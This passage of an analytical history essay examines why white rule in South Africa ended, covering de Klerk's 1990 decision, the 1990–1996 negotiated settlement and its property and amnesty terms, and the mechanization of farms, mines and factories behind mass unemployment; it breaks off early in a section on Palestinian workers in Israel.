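Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the cost of distant wars and preferred to settle them. This mattered a great deal to MK because, by Kasrils's estimate, about 2,000 of its fighters had trained in the Soviet Union and 800 in East Germany. The Spectator (1989) quotes a report in which activists who had met the ANC in Lusaka warned that even Moscow seemed to be tiring of the armed struggle.

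In April 1989 the Communist Party, an ANC ally, adopted a program that still called for a seizure of power and warned against negotiating from weakness. Kasrils writes that most of the party's leaders did not know how far the secret talks had gone. Within a year, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. Callinicos writes that this threw the South African left into disarray, and that Joe Slovo, the Communist Party's leader, was soon assuring businessmen that socialism and markets were compatible.

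Ministers had long told whites that they faced a "total onslaught" directed from Moscow, and that an ANC government would be a Soviet client. The retreat made both claims much harder to believe. It also took away an argument the government had used in Washington and London, that the West needed white South Africa as an ally against communism. That argument was already losing force by 1986, when Congress imposed sanctions while the Cold War was still going on.

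### De Klerk takes over

Botha had a stroke in January 1989 and gave up the leadership of the National Party. In February its members of Parliament chose de Klerk over the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, by 69 votes to 61. De Klerk had a conservative reputation, and few people expected him to legalize the ANC. Botha stayed on as president until August, when his cabinet pushed him out.

De Klerk relied less on the generals than Botha had. In October 1989 he released Walter Sisulu and other veteran prisoners, and he allowed huge opposition rallies, which Southern Africa Report called unprecedented. But in November a booklet from the Anti-Apartheid Movement (1989) argued that he had done nothing to destroy apartheid.

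On 2 February 1990 he told Parliament that he was legalizing the ANC, the Communist Party and the Pan Africanist Congress, a rival liberation movement, and that he would release Mandela unconditionally. He gave four main reasons for lifting the bans:

- Events in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had weakened organizations that depended on support from there.
- The organizations were less of a threat to security than when the government had banned them.
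- Their recent statements showed more willingness to accept a peaceful solution.
- The police believed they could deal with violence without the bans.

These reasons explain why legalizing the ANC was safe, but they explain little about why it was desirable, and a president speaking to a white Parliament was unlikely to say that strikes or sanctions had forced him to act. De Klerk later told his brother and biographer, Wimpie, that the Soviet collapse had pulled the carpet out from under the ANC and that the government had to seize the opportunity. He also thought white Rhodesians had waited too long to negotiate, and he wanted to do so while his government was still strong.

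The speech surprised the ANC. Two weeks earlier, Sisulu had speculated that the organization might be legal by the end of the year. Lodge concludes that the ANC was not ready to return from exile, but that its prospects there were quickly getting worse. The African National Congress (1990) welcomed the end of the ban on the Communist Party but refused for the moment to suspend the armed struggle or support an end to sanctions.

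### Why February 1990?

De Klerk spoke twelve weeks after the Berlin Wall opened. That timing is the best evidence for the view, held by Levy among others, that the Soviet collapse explains the end of apartheid better than sanctions do, and it fits de Klerk's own explanation. But the government was already talking to Mandela and the exiled ANC before the Wall opened, though Soviet policy in Africa had also begun to change by then. The events of November 1989 probably had more effect on how soon de Klerk acted and how far he went than on whether he negotiated.

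The Soviet retreat also makes the government's concession puzzling, because it weakened the ANC. A government does not usually make its largest concession to an opponent that has just lost its main backer. If white rule had been stable and easy to sustain, de Klerk could have used the ANC's weakness to keep it banned.

Strikes, revolt and the loss of foreign credit had made white rule hard to sustain by the mid-1980s, but Botha still thought a settlement too dangerous. By 1990 white rule was still hard to sustain and a settlement looked less dangerous, which helps explain de Klerk's choice. The risings and the strength of the unions, which Callinicos sees as decisive, explain the pressure on de Klerk better than they explain why he acted when he did, since both had been clear for several years.

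The change of president also mattered. Botha knew about the New York agreement, the loss of credit and the talks with Mandela, but kept the ANC illegal. Without his stroke, he might have stayed in office into the 1990s. Du Plessis had a more reformist reputation than de Klerk, so the narrow vote between them probably mattered less than Botha's departure.

De Klerk believed that the ANC had been weakened and that he was dealing with it from a position of strength. This helps explain why, in February 1990, he still expected to negotiate a constitution that would keep a Black majority from governing alone.

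## The negotiated settlement and its price, 1990–1996

De Klerk negotiated for almost four years and did not get that constitution. In November 1993 the parties agreed on an interim constitution that differed sharply from what his National Party had wanted in early 1992:

| Issue | National Party proposal, 1992 | Interim constitution, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the final constitution | The parties, then the existing Parliament | An elected assembly, bound by 34 agreed principles |
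| Majority needed in an elected assembly | Three-quarters | Two-thirds |
| Cabinet | Equal shares for the three main parties | Seats roughly in proportion to votes, until 1999 |
| Presidency | Rotates among those parties | One president, elected by the National Assembly |

Because the final constitution needed a two-thirds majority, the National Party and Inkatha, the Zulu-based party that ran the KwaZulu homeland, did not have enough seats between them to block it. They held 147 of the 490 seats in the assembly that wrote it, 17 short of the 164 needed. Under a three-quarters rule, 123 would have been enough.

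### From the first accords to the election

In May and August 1990 the government and the ANC signed accords on freeing prisoners, bringing exiles home and suspending the armed struggle. In 1991 Parliament repealed the Land Acts, the Group Areas Act and the law that classified people by race. That December, 19 parties and governments opened the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). COSATU applied for a seat but did not get one, so the ANC and the Communist Party had to speak for the unions.

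The National Party was losing by-elections to the Conservatives, who called the talks a betrayal. On 17 March 1992 de Klerk asked white voters whether he should continue the talks, and 68.7 percent said yes. Rejecting them would probably have brought back sanctions and the sports boycott, which had just begun to ease.

CODESA broke down in May over how to write the constitution. The ANC had offered a compromise in the last hours, but according to South African History Online, the ANC withdrew it on 26 May and turned to mass action. On the night of 17 June, attackers from a workers' hostel, most of them Inkatha supporters, killed 45 people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the government of complicity and left the talks.

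On 3 and 4 August about four million people stayed home from work, by the ANC's and COSATU's count. Employers and COSATU had discussed a joint one-day shutdown in July but failed to agree on one. Some in the ANC alliance wanted to go further and remove the government through street protest, as East Germans had done in 1989. Politicsweb's *The SACP since 1990* links this "Leipzig" option to Ronnie Kasrils and to the march on Bisho, the capital of the Ciskei homeland, on 7 September. Ciskei soldiers opened fire and killed 28 marchers.

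On 26 September, after the killings at Bisho had frightened both sides, de Klerk and Mandela signed the Record of Understanding. The government accepted that an elected assembly would write the constitution, and the ANC accepted a transitional government of national unity. In 1988 ministers had ignored a stayaway of two to three million people, but this time they gave up a central demand within eight weeks of the strike. The strike's size probably mattered less than the government's lack of alternatives, because it could not ban the ANC again without losing the trade, loans and white support it was negotiating to keep.

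Talks resumed in April 1993 with 26 parties, though a proposal usually passed once the ANC and the National Party agreed on it. That month a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, the Communist Party's popular general secretary. Mandela appealed for calm on television, and by June the negotiators had set an election date. South Africans of all races began voting on 27 April 1994. The ANC won 62.6 percent, the National Party 20.4 percent and Inkatha 10.5 percent.

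Political violence killed far more people during the talks than during the township revolt. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that about 14,000 people died between mid-1990 and the election, a yearly rate more than three times that of the revolt's first two years. Many died in fighting between ANC and Inkatha supporters in Natal and around Johannesburg. The government had secretly subsidized Inkatha, and some members of the security forces helped arm its fighters.

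### Slovo's case for a sunset clause

By 1992 the ANC and the government could each wreck the country, but neither could rule it alone. The ANC could keep workers out of the factories and make the townships ungovernable, but it could not defeat the army. Although the government could keep troops in the townships, it could not make the economy grow or persuade most people to accept its authority.

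In *Negotiations*, an article in the magazine African Communist, Joe Slovo (1992) of the Communist Party proposed a sunset clause, a term that protects the outgoing side for a fixed period. The new constitution would require power sharing for a set number of years and would respect the contracts of white officials, soldiers and police officers, or compensate them for retiring. The Independent reported that he judged a compromise by whether it would permanently block the advance toward democracy. That standard allowed a guarantee with an end date but ruled out a permanent white veto.

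Slovo expected the ANC to win the election but hold only part of the power. In an interview abridged in Dixon's *Winning democracy in South Africa* (1992), he said that the army, police, civil service, courts and economy would at first remain largely in the same hands. People in those positions could sabotage a new government, but would have less reason to if their salaries and pensions were safe. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* points out that the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over.

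ANC militants called the proposals "monstrous". Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's leadership, gave the fullest reply in *The strategic debate in the ANC* (1992). He argued that the movement was starting to look for common ground with its enemy when it should have been organizing people to defeat it. If the ANC kept the old police and army, he warned, it would be "building its own funeral pyre", because gentle treatment by democrats emboldens armed forces. The unionist Sam Shilowa, in *Negotiations*, a response to Slovo's paper, also argued against making concessions for the government's sake.

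Jordan and Slovo agreed that the old officers were dangerous but disagreed about whether the officers would do more harm if they kept their jobs or lost them. Some of Slovo's critics wanted to wait until the ANC could force a complete surrender. His best argument against waiting was that there was no guarantee the ANC would be any stronger in two years. Meanwhile, the economy it hoped to inherit was getting worse, and poor people were finding it harder to keep up strikes and protests.

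The ANC's working committee adopted a version of his proposals in November 1992, and its full executive endorsed them the following February.

### Five years of shared government

According to *South Africa's interim constitution passed* (Dixon, 1993), any party that won at least 20 of the 400 National Assembly seats could claim a share of a cabinet of up to 27 ministers. A party with 80 seats could name a deputy president. The National Party won 82, so de Klerk became one of Mandela's two deputies. His party got six ministries, Inkatha three and the ANC eighteen.

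The National Party's ministers could argue in cabinet but had no veto. De Klerk had wanted a two-thirds rule for important cabinet decisions but dropped the demand on the last night of the talks. His party left the government in mid-1996, just over two years into the five it had been guaranteed. The assembly had recently adopted the final constitution, which did not continue compulsory power sharing.

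### Officials' jobs and pensions

The interim constitution kept existing officials in their posts, guaranteed them fair pensions and barred the government from changing their retirement age without their consent. These terms protected many Afrikaner families, who relied heavily on state jobs, as well as hundreds of thousands of Black teachers, nurses, police officers and homeland officials.

The new government could still change the civil service. It promoted Black officials quickly and paid many white officials to leave early. As a result, it lost experienced people as well as some it wanted to leave.

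### Property

Business leaders had worried since the 1980s that an ANC government would nationalize the mines and banks. The interim constitution protected property rights and allowed expropriation only for public purposes and with compensation. If the owner and the state could not agree on an amount, a court would set "just and equitable" compensation, weighing market value alongside other factors, such as how the owner had acquired the property.

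The final constitution of 1996 moved further toward land reform. Section 25 allows expropriation "in the public interest", which it defines to include land reform, and adds past state subsidies to the factors that affect compensation. A court can therefore award less than market value for a farm if public money paid for part of that value. People who lost land under racist laws after 19 June 1913, the date of the Natives Land Act, can claim it back or ask for compensation. The date excludes most of the land that Africans lost by conquest.

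Employers wanted the final constitution to include a right to lock out their workers, and on 30 April 1996 COSATU called a one-day national strike against it. The final constitution protects the right to strike and does not mention lockouts.

### Amnesty for the truth

The security forces wanted a general amnesty before the election. The negotiators promised amnesty for political crimes in a closing passage of the interim constitution but left the conditions to the next Parliament. In 1995 Parliament required people seeking amnesty to apply individually, show that their crimes had a political aim and disclose all the relevant facts. Anyone who did not apply could still face trial.

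The Truth and Reconciliation Commission received just over 7,100 applications for amnesty. By November 2000 it had granted 849 and refused 5,392, and later decisions raised the total granted to nearly 1,200. Most of the refusals went to prisoners whose crimes had no political aim. Some police officers told families where to find the bodies of people they had killed, which trials might never have revealed, but few army officers applied.

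Amnesty in return for the truth works only if those who stay silent have reason to fear prosecution. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, who took only a handful to court. Families of the dead sued the government over this, and in 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry under a retired judge, Sisi Khampepe. It is investigating whether politicians blocked the cases (Thamm, 2026, *Khampepe Commission connects old political interference to today’s criminal justice crisis*).

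Lukhanyo Calata, whose father the security police murdered in 1985, told the Khampepe Commission that John Jeffery, then deputy justice minister, had said to him in 2017 that the missing apartheid prosecutions were part of the "negotiated settlement". Jeffery denied this (Daily Maverick, 2026, *'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions*). Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, also denies any political interference and blames the prosecuting authority (Sokutu, 2026, *‘THE NPA SHOULD TAKE FULL RESPONSIBILITY FOR FAILING TRC VICTIMS AND FAMILIES’*). He and former president Jacob Zuma tried to have Sisi Khampepe removed from the inquiry, but the Constitutional Court dismissed their application in August 2026 (Thamm, 2026, *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*). The commission's report is due on 18 December 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *Khampepe Commission Tests South Africa's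 Rule of Law*).

The published terms contain no promise to drop prosecutions. If the inquiry finds that politicians privately agreed to one, victims' families lost more under the settlement than the negotiators admitted.

### Why whites could believe the promises

The ANC could promise an official his pension in 1993, but from 1994 it would control Parliament and could break that promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Such a promise is believable only if the new rulers would lose more than they gained by breaking it, so the side giving up office usually has to keep some other kind of power.

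Suppose a government seizes a mine that earns its owners R1 billion a year. The engineers leave, and its earnings fall to R400 million. Investors elsewhere get scared and cancel projects that would have paid R600 million a year in taxes. The government ends up R200 million a year worse off, so the owners have some reason to trust it not to seize the mine, even if they dislike it.

White South Africans kept several kinds of power. They owned most of the country's capital and could move some of it abroad or stop investing. They also held most senior professional and technical jobs, and after decades of unequal schooling the state could not quickly replace them. The ANC also knew how closely lenders and investors watched its appointments. Mandela at first kept de Klerk's finance minister and later replaced him with a banker, and the governor of the Reserve Bank stayed until 1999.

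The officer corps was still largely white. Constand Viljoen, a retired head of the defense force, had gathered a far-right following that might have started a civil war. In March 1994 armed whites went into Bophuthatswana to help keep its leader in power, but they failed and were humiliated. Viljoen then entered his new party in the election. General Georg Meiring, who had commanded the old defense force, commanded the new one until 1998, when MK's Siphiwe Nyanda succeeded him.

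Some of these forms of power lasted longer than others. By the end of the 1990s the new government had appointed its own generals and many of its own officials, and the National Party had left the cabinet. Private wealth was much harder to replace, and its owners still have it, with a property clause to protect it.

### Land and wealth since 1994

The ANC planned to transfer 30 percent of white-owned farmland within five years. It later moved the deadline to 2014 and missed that as well. By the late 2010s official programs had transferred roughly a tenth, although private purchases by Black buyers added to this.

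The last official land audit to record owners' race dates from 2017. It found this distribution of farms and agricultural holdings owned by individuals:

| Owners | Share of individually owned farmland |
|---|---|
| White | 72% |
| Coloured | 15% |
| Indian | 5% |
| African | 4% |

Co-owners and others owned the rest. These figures exclude land owned by companies and trusts, which the register does not classify by race, and the communal land of the former homelands, where millions of Africans live. They still show how little farmland African individuals own in a country whose population was 81 percent African and 7 percent white in the 2022 census.

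Wealth is harder to measure because surveys tend to miss the very rich. Surveys from the mid-2010s suggest that the typical African household had about a twentieth of the wealth of the typical white one. Income is less unequal. In the official household survey of 2022–23, white-headed households averaged about R676,000 a year and African-headed ones about R144,000. A growing Black middle class has narrowed the racial income gap, but unemployment has kept many African households from earning anything.

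### The Expropriation Act

The Expropriation Act, Parliament's most direct attempt to use the property clause, has not yet taken effect. It allows the state to expropriate property in the public interest without paying for it, where that would be just and equitable. Examples include abandoned land and land that its owner leaves unused while waiting for its price to rise.

The government published the Expropriation Act in January 2025, but the president did not set a date for it to take effect (Ngcukaitobi, *Expropriation Act*, 2025). LawLibrary lists it as not yet in force (*Expropriation Act, 2024*, 2024), and Moonstone reported in 2026 that the president had still not issued the proclamation (*SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*). Donald Trump nevertheless cited the Act when he cut American aid to South Africa in February 2025.

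The Western Cape High Court heard three challenges to the Expropriation Act together in August 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. The Institute of Race Relations' *IRR Legal challenges Expropriation Act* (2026) argues that the Act exposes owners, including Black people who received land through land reform, to arbitrary losses. The Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge* presents the reply of the Association for Rural Advancement (AFRA), a land rights group, that the Act does not automatically deny any owner compensation and that a court must still assess each case. AFRA also argues that farmers who profited from generations of unpaid labor should not profit again from compensation.

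The Democratic Alliance, one of the challengers to the Expropriation Act in court, belongs to the governing coalition (Hawker 2026, *Unpacked*). Dean Macpherson, the minister responsible for the Act, is a member of the party, and he declined to tell the court whether he thought the Act was constitutional. *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case* (Bandla 2026) reports that one of the judges suspected this was a political decision.

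### A necessary price or too much?

Defenders of the settlement point first to the war it may have prevented. The old army was intact, the far right was arming, and thousands of people were dying each year while the parties negotiated. The concessions were also limited, and within five years of the Record of Understanding, South Africa had a majority government and a constitution without a white veto. An essay on Politicsweb defends the sunset clauses in Lenin's terms, as a tactical retreat that let the movement advance later.

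Critics on the left answer that the ANC won political office but did not change the economy. Whites who had gained from cheap labor and land kept most of their gains. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission suggested a wealth tax to help pay for reparations, but the government rejected it and gave each recognized victim a single payment of R30,000.

The critics are right about who kept the wealth, but the written guarantees only partly explain why. Although Section 25 has allowed compensation below market value since 1997, the government for years chose to buy land from willing sellers at market prices, and it spent little on land reform. In 2017 an official panel led by former president Kgalema Motlanthe found that corruption, poor administration and lack of political will had held back land reform more than the cost of compensation had.

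Labor tenants, who work for a farmer in return for the use of some land, have depended on that administration. A 1996 law let them claim the land they used. *Land Court keeps lost labour tenant claims alive* (Broughton, 2026) reports that for decades officials failed even to notify the landowners of thousands of claims. The property clause did not cause that failure. The article also reports that in November 2026 the Land Court ordered the department to list the claims.

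The fear of losing investors probably limited the government more than any written rule did. It gave the government reason to avoid a wealth tax or large seizures even where the constitution allowed them. The government never seriously tried to take more, so it is hard to know how much more it could have taken before investors left. A tougher bargain in 1993 would not have removed that fear unless the ANC had also found another source of capital and skills.

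Slovo's sunset clause looks like a small concession for what it achieved. The ANC gave up some cabinet seats for two years and took on a large bill for salaries and pensions, and officials and officers gained a reason to serve the new government. Leaving productive wealth with the same owners was a larger concession and had no end date. Workers gained the vote and a constitutional right to strike, but owners could still decide how many workers to employ and how many to replace with machines.

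## Mechanization and the turn from labor shortage to mass unemployment, 1960 to today

Employers had been replacing Black workers with machines long before the settlement of 1993, which makes the end of apartheid harder to explain. Around 1950, employers complained constantly that they could not find enough African workers, yet the government was taking rights away from Africans. By the time the government was preparing to negotiate, in 1990, employers had far more unskilled applicants than jobs. If whites gave up power simply because they needed Black labor, they should have done so around 1950, when it was scarce.

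### Tractors replace tenants

In the 1940s many white farmers still depended on African families for more than their labor. A sharecropper brought his own oxen and plow, worked the land with his family and gave the owner part of the crop. A labor tenant had a field and grazing for his own cattle. Some sharecroppers and tenants did well. Nattrass and Seekings cite the sharecropper Kas Maine, who hired 25 people for the 1948–49 harvest and earned £300, about a teacher's yearly salary, after paying them and his landlord.

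A farmer with a tractor no longer needed a tenant's oxen, and because crops were selling well, he wanted the tenant's field for himself. South Africa had 20,000 tractors in 1946, 48,000 in 1950 and almost 120,000 in 1960. Combine harvesters and chemical weed killers further reduced the need for hand labor in the 1960s. The government subsidized the machines and eliminated sharecropping, and by 1970 labor tenancy survived in only a few areas.

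A labor shortage would normally have forced farmers to raise wages. White farmers had instead persuaded the government to tighten the pass laws, and now the government also helped pay for machines. These policies kept farm workers from gaining leverage from the shortage.

Even as farms mechanized, the number of Africans living on white-owned farms rose slightly in each decade from the 1950s to the 1970s. Officials removed roughly as many people to the homelands as the farm population gained through natural growth. Those who stayed became more dependent on their employers because they lost most of their land and cattle. Their own crops and animals provided about 20 percent of their income in 1950 and less than 10 percent in 1970.

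Employment on the farms was shrinking by then. Fedderke, Henderson and colleagues, in *Changing Factor Market Conditions in South Africa*, calculated average yearly growth in employment for 48 sectors of the economy. Compounding their rates gives these approximate levels, with 1970 set at 100:

| Sector | 1970 | 1990 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 100 | 83 | 78 |
| Gold and uranium mining | 100 | 117 | 81 |
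| Textiles | 100 | 101 | 82 |
| General government | 100 | 235 | 245 |

### The mines lose their foreign workers

Physical conditions underground made gold mines harder to mechanize than farms. Mine owners had kept labor cheap by recruiting abroad. In 1959, 58 percent of the 432,000 African workers the Chamber of Mines recruited came from outside South Africa, and by 1973 about 78 percent of Black mineworkers were foreign.

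Low pay had driven South Africans away from the mines. Black miners earned 85 percent as much as Black factory workers in 1936 but only 33 percent as much in 1971. Foreigners also suited the mine owners. In the early twentieth century Mozambicans signed on for at least a year and stayed for eighteen months on average, while South Africans stayed for about eight months. Foreigners could not claim political rights in South Africa, and an owner could send them home.

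But their governments could call them home too. Tanzania and Zambia stopped the recruiting of their citizens in the 1960s, without much effect on the mines. Malawi supplied far more men. When President Hastings Banda suspended recruitment in 1974, after the plane crash that killed Malawian miners, many Malawians already at work decided to leave before their contracts ended. At one point the mines reportedly had only three-quarters of the men they needed underground. The Chamber's recruiting agencies recorded these numbers of foreign workers:

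| End of year | From Malawi | From Mozambique | All foreign workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 128,000 | 99,400 | 335,900 |
| 1975 | 8,500 | 118,000 | 242,900 |
| 1983 | 16,100 | 45,500 | 196,800 |

Mine owners had feared that Mozambique's new socialist government would also withdraw its workers. The government sent more of them in 1975, but new administrative procedures then slowed their departure, and within a year the number had fallen by more than half.

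Banda had withheld tens of thousands of workers at once, which African miners could not do in 1946. To make sure nobody could do it again, the owners spread their recruiting over more countries and aimed for a workforce that was about 60 percent South African. They could afford to raise wages because the gold price was rising. By 1978 Black miners earned 70 percent as much as Black factory workers, and plenty of South Africans wanted the work. That year Banda asked the mines to take about 20,000 Malawians a year again, but they took fewer. In the late 1980s the Chamber stopped recruiting in Malawi altogether, partly because of an AIDS epidemic there.

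### Fewer men, longer careers

Until the 1970s a miner usually worked for one contract, went home for some months and then perhaps signed another. Other men took his place while he was away, so several families could live partly off one job. If each man worked eight months of the year, a mine with 100 jobs would employ 150 men.

From the late 1970s the mines began to employ fewer, better-trained men all year round. These "career miners" had to return to the same mine promptly after their leave or lose their jobs. If 150 men had shared the work before, 100 would now have steady work and better pay, and the other 50 would have no work. Nattrass and Seekings quote the geographer Jonathan Crush, who wrote that the change "shut out a whole generation of new work-seekers".

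It also strengthened the position of the men who stayed. An owner who had trained a drill operator did not want to lose him, and a man who expected to spend his life at one mine had good reason to join a union. Owners were less able to use foreign workers against a union of South Africans. These changes probably helped the National Union of Mineworkers grow so quickly in the 1980s, though the mass dismissals of 1987 showed that owners could still replace many of its members.

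The industry itself then began to shrink. Gold mines employed more than 536,000 people in 1988, close to the peak, according to The Outlier (2025). They employed 217,000 in 2000 and 94,000 in 2023. The main cause was the rising cost of digging deeper once the easily reached gold had run out, not mechanization. Some of the jobs moved to platinum mining, where employment doubled to 183,000 over the same period. The Minerals Council's *Mining resilient as it adds 3,000 jobs in 2025* (2026) puts employment in all mining at 472,000 in 2025 and reports that high prices had brought a modest rise in gold jobs.

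The mine workforce, which had been central to white dependence on Black labor, began its steepest decline at about the time white rule ended. If the mines had run out of gold that was cheap to mine twenty years earlier, the miners' union would have been much weaker in the 1980s, though factory and shop workers would still have had their own leverage.

### Why factories bought machines

Factories kept adding machinery even though many people were looking for work. One reason was that interest rates stayed below inflation for years, which made borrowing cheap. If a manufacturer borrowed R100,000 for a year at 10 percent interest while prices rose by 14 percent, he repaid R110,000, which bought only as much as about R96,500 had when he took out the loan. The government also offered generous tax breaks and investment subsidies, and wages were rising. Nattrass and Seekings estimate that the cost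 of capital relative to labor fell by about half between the 1960s and the early 1980s.

The government also made it harder to hire Africans, most directly through the limits it set in 1967. Ministers wanted white areas to depend less on African workers, and cheap machinery helped. Some state-owned plants, such as those where Sasol made oil from coal, used enormous amounts of capital and relatively few workers.

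Machines could also reduce employers' need for scarce white artisans, but the artisans, unlike unskilled African workers, had the power to resist. Mechanization therefore mostly replaced many unskilled workers with fewer semi-skilled ones. Forklift trucks, cranes and similar equipment cut the African workforce in manufacturing by about 10 percent, and the remaining jobs took more skill and paid better.

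After 1973, employers also had to worry about strikes. In a 1991 survey, manufacturers most often cited "labour problems" to explain the continuing move toward machines. This is some of the best evidence that employers came to need fewer Black workers because those workers had used their leverage successfully. But employers were then in a long conflict with the unions and had reason to blame them, and the survey did not measure how many jobs were lost because of strikes. Factories had also been moving toward machines since the 1960s, when Africans hardly ever went on strike. Strikes probably sped up a change that cheap credit and government policy had already started.

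Unions may also have added to unemployment through the industrial councils. Once COSATU's unions had enough members to influence the councils, they used them to raise minimum wages. Large firms often supported industry-wide minimums because these prevented smaller competitors from undercutting them by paying less. Nattrass and Seekings argue that the minimums kept out small, low-wage firms that might have hired unskilled people, and so increased unemployment. The argument is plausible, but the economy was also growing slowly, and they do not estimate how many jobs were lost.

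### From labor shortage to unemployment

In 1949 researchers in Keiskammahoek, a poor district of the Ciskei, found households that could not farm all their land because they had too few workers. Four decades later up to half the labor force there was unemployed.

Employers across the country complained of labor shortages in the 1940s and 1950s. Africans who were legally in town could often turn down the worst jobs and wait for a decent one, so farmers and mine owners had trouble competing for workers. By the late 1970s, crowds of men surrounded the few recruiters who came to the labor bureaus. At Maluti, in the Transkei, 4,000 people applied for 300 vacancies in 1978. In King William's Town, people looking for work flattened the fence around the bureau when officials announced jobs.

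Nobody knows exactly how fast unemployment rose. The official unemployment register left out Africans, and the census counted many jobless Africans as "peasant farmers" or "housewives". The economists John Knight and Charles Simkins instead estimated the gap between the number of people able to work and the work available. By their estimates, the gap widened in the 1950s but grew little in the 1960s and 1970s.

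That seems hard to reconcile with the crowds at the labor bureaus. Nattrass and Seekings suggest that the change was mainly in how people shared the work. In 1955 many men worked for part of the year and spent the rest at home, where their families still had some land. By 1975 more jobs were permanent, so some men worked all year and others hardly at all. People without jobs also had less to fall back on, since by 1967 farming in the reserves met only about a quarter of residents' food needs.

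Unemployment clearly worsened in the 1980s, when farms, mines and factories all cut jobs. By 1994 more than a third of the African labor force wanted work and could not find it. Fedderke and colleagues stress that South Africa had created too few jobs since the 1970s, so the policies of the 1990s cannot have started the problem.

Those policies did not solve unemployment either. In the third quarter of 2026, the official unemployment rate for people of all races was 33.7 percent, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). About 8.6 million people were looking for work, while 16.8 million had jobs. Another 3.7 million had given up looking. Counting them and others on the edge of the labor market raises the rate to 44 percent. Among people aged 15 to 34, the official rate was 47.3 percent.

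### Did the homelands hold people whom employers did not need?

In 1976 the Marxists Martin Legassick and Harold Wolpe argued that the homelands had taken on a new purpose. Wolpe's 1972 article had been about reserve farming and wages, but the two now drew on Marx's idea of a relative surplus population. As firms invest in machines, they need fewer workers for each unit of output, and there are more people than employers can use. Legassick and Wolpe argued that the South African state sent many of these surplus people to the homelands, where it could keep them cheaply and away from the towns, and let employers recruit them through the labor bureaus when they needed more workers.

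This fits the removals from mechanizing farms well. In Limehill, a resettlement area in KwaZulu, a survey in the late 1970s found 42 percent unemployment, the highest rate in any such survey from that period.

It is less clear how useful these people were to employers. In Marx's account, the unemployed compete with workers who have jobs and so hold down their wages. The men who lined up to replace striking miners in 1987 did compete in this way. But Black workers' real wages rose until 1984, while unemployment was already high, so the jobless cannot have held wages down much in the 1970s. Many people in places like Limehill had little schooling, no contacts in the towns and no permission to go there, so a car factory that needed a machine operator was unlikely to hire them.

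The estimates by Knight and Simkins also make it harder to argue that machines were producing a growing surplus of workers in the 1960s, because the gap between workers and work should then have widened more than it did. Legassick and Wolpe were probably right about what the homelands had become, but the way employers divided up jobs explains the open unemployment of the 1970s at least as well as a fall in the total amount of work does.

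### Who gained leverage and who lost it

By 1990 employers needed a smaller share of the Black population, but not necessarily fewer Black workers. Fedderke and colleagues found that between 1970 and 1990 employment grew, on average, in all of their 48 sectors except farming, domestic service and glassmaking. Averaged across sectors, employment grew by about 2.2 percent a year, while the population grew by about 2.4 percent. The employment average overstates how many jobs the economy added, because it counts small industries as much as large ones, and it hides the losses of the 1980s.

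Almost all African workers were unskilled until 1960. By 1980, fewer than half of those in the Johannesburg area were unskilled. In 1994, COSATU surveyed its members and found that employers classed only 30 percent of them as unskilled.

This largely explains why white rule ended during a labor surplus. In 1950 employers wanted more unskilled workers, but the pass laws kept these workers divided and easy to dismiss. By the 1980s employers depended on several million Black workers who had steady jobs and unions, and many of them took months to train. They had much more leverage than the workers of 1950, even though employers had wanted a larger share of Africans then.

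The people who had lost their place on a farm or could no longer get a mining contract had no leverage as workers, but they could still make white rule more expensive in other ways. Nattrass and Seekings point out that the revolt of 1984 was at first strongest around the Vaal and on the East Rand, where factories were doing badly and hardship had grown. But protests by jobless people affected whites mainly because the townships also housed whites' workers and customers. A protest in a resettlement camp far from any white town cost employers almost nothing.

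### Pensions, grants and votes since 1994

The state had paid small pensions to poor elderly Africans since 1944, but for almost twenty-five years after 1948 it refused to raise their real value. It then began to increase them, and in 1993 it made the maximum pension the same for all races. By then the African pension was worth almost five times what it had been before the early 1970s, and in some homelands it had become one of the main sources of income. Around 1982 pensions provided about a sixth of what poor and middle-income households in the Transkei lived on, and farming provided almost nothing.

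The pension grew before Africans could vote, so voting cannot explain the increase. Nattrass and Seekings think the late apartheid government spent more on Africans partly to keep the country stable. Unrest therefore probably brought some money to people whose labor nobody wanted. But a typical very poor household in 1994 was headed by an unemployed woman in her forties or fifties who was too young for a pension and had no relative who received one.

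Democratic governments extended the system to many such households. A grant for the children of poor parents began in 1998 and now reaches about 13 million children. In 2020, during the pandemic, the government introduced a monthly payment of R350 for working-age adults without an income, and has repeatedly renewed it. These grants went to people who could not strike, which suggests that having the vote can help people even when nobody needs their labor.

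But grants have not led to jobs. In *Class, Race, and Inequality in South Africa*, Seekings and Nattrass show that the country redistributes an unusually large amount for a developing economy through its budget. They argue that inequality still stayed extreme after 1994 because the government made no major policy change to stop unemployment from rising. Its labor laws of 1995 to 1998 strengthened the bargaining system that served workers with jobs.

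COSATU was allied with the ruling party and could call a national strike if it disliked a law. The unemployed had millions of votes but no comparable organization, and they could pressure a government mainly at elections. In 2024 the government raised the adult grant to R370 a month, about 1 percent of average pay in mining the following year.

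## Israel's replacement of Palestinian workers, 1967 to today

Employers can replace workers with other people as well as with machines. South African mine owners did this by recruiting abroad, and Israel has replaced most of the Palestinians who used to work on its building sites and farms. Israel captured the West Bank and the Gaza Strip in the June 1967 war. Palestinians there cannot vote for Israel's parliament, unlike Israel's Palestinian minority, who are citizens. Israel and its critics dispute whether its rule over these territories is apartheid, but the answer doesn't affect how much leverage the workers had.

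### A lopsided dependence

After the 1967 war, the Israeli government let Palestinians from the territories take jobs in Israel, partly to bind the two economies together. Israeli employers paid much more than employers in the territories, and most workers commuted. The counts for 1970 and 1982 come from an encyclopedia article, *Palestinian workers in Israel*. The counts from 2022 on come from *The situation of workers of the occupied Arab territories* (2026), by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency.

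| Year | Palestinians from the territories working in Israel |
|---|---|
| 1970 | about 20,000 |
| 1982 | 75,000 |
| 1987 | about 109,000 |
| 1992 | 115,600 |
| 1996 | under 63,000 |
| Mid-2000 | 136,000 |
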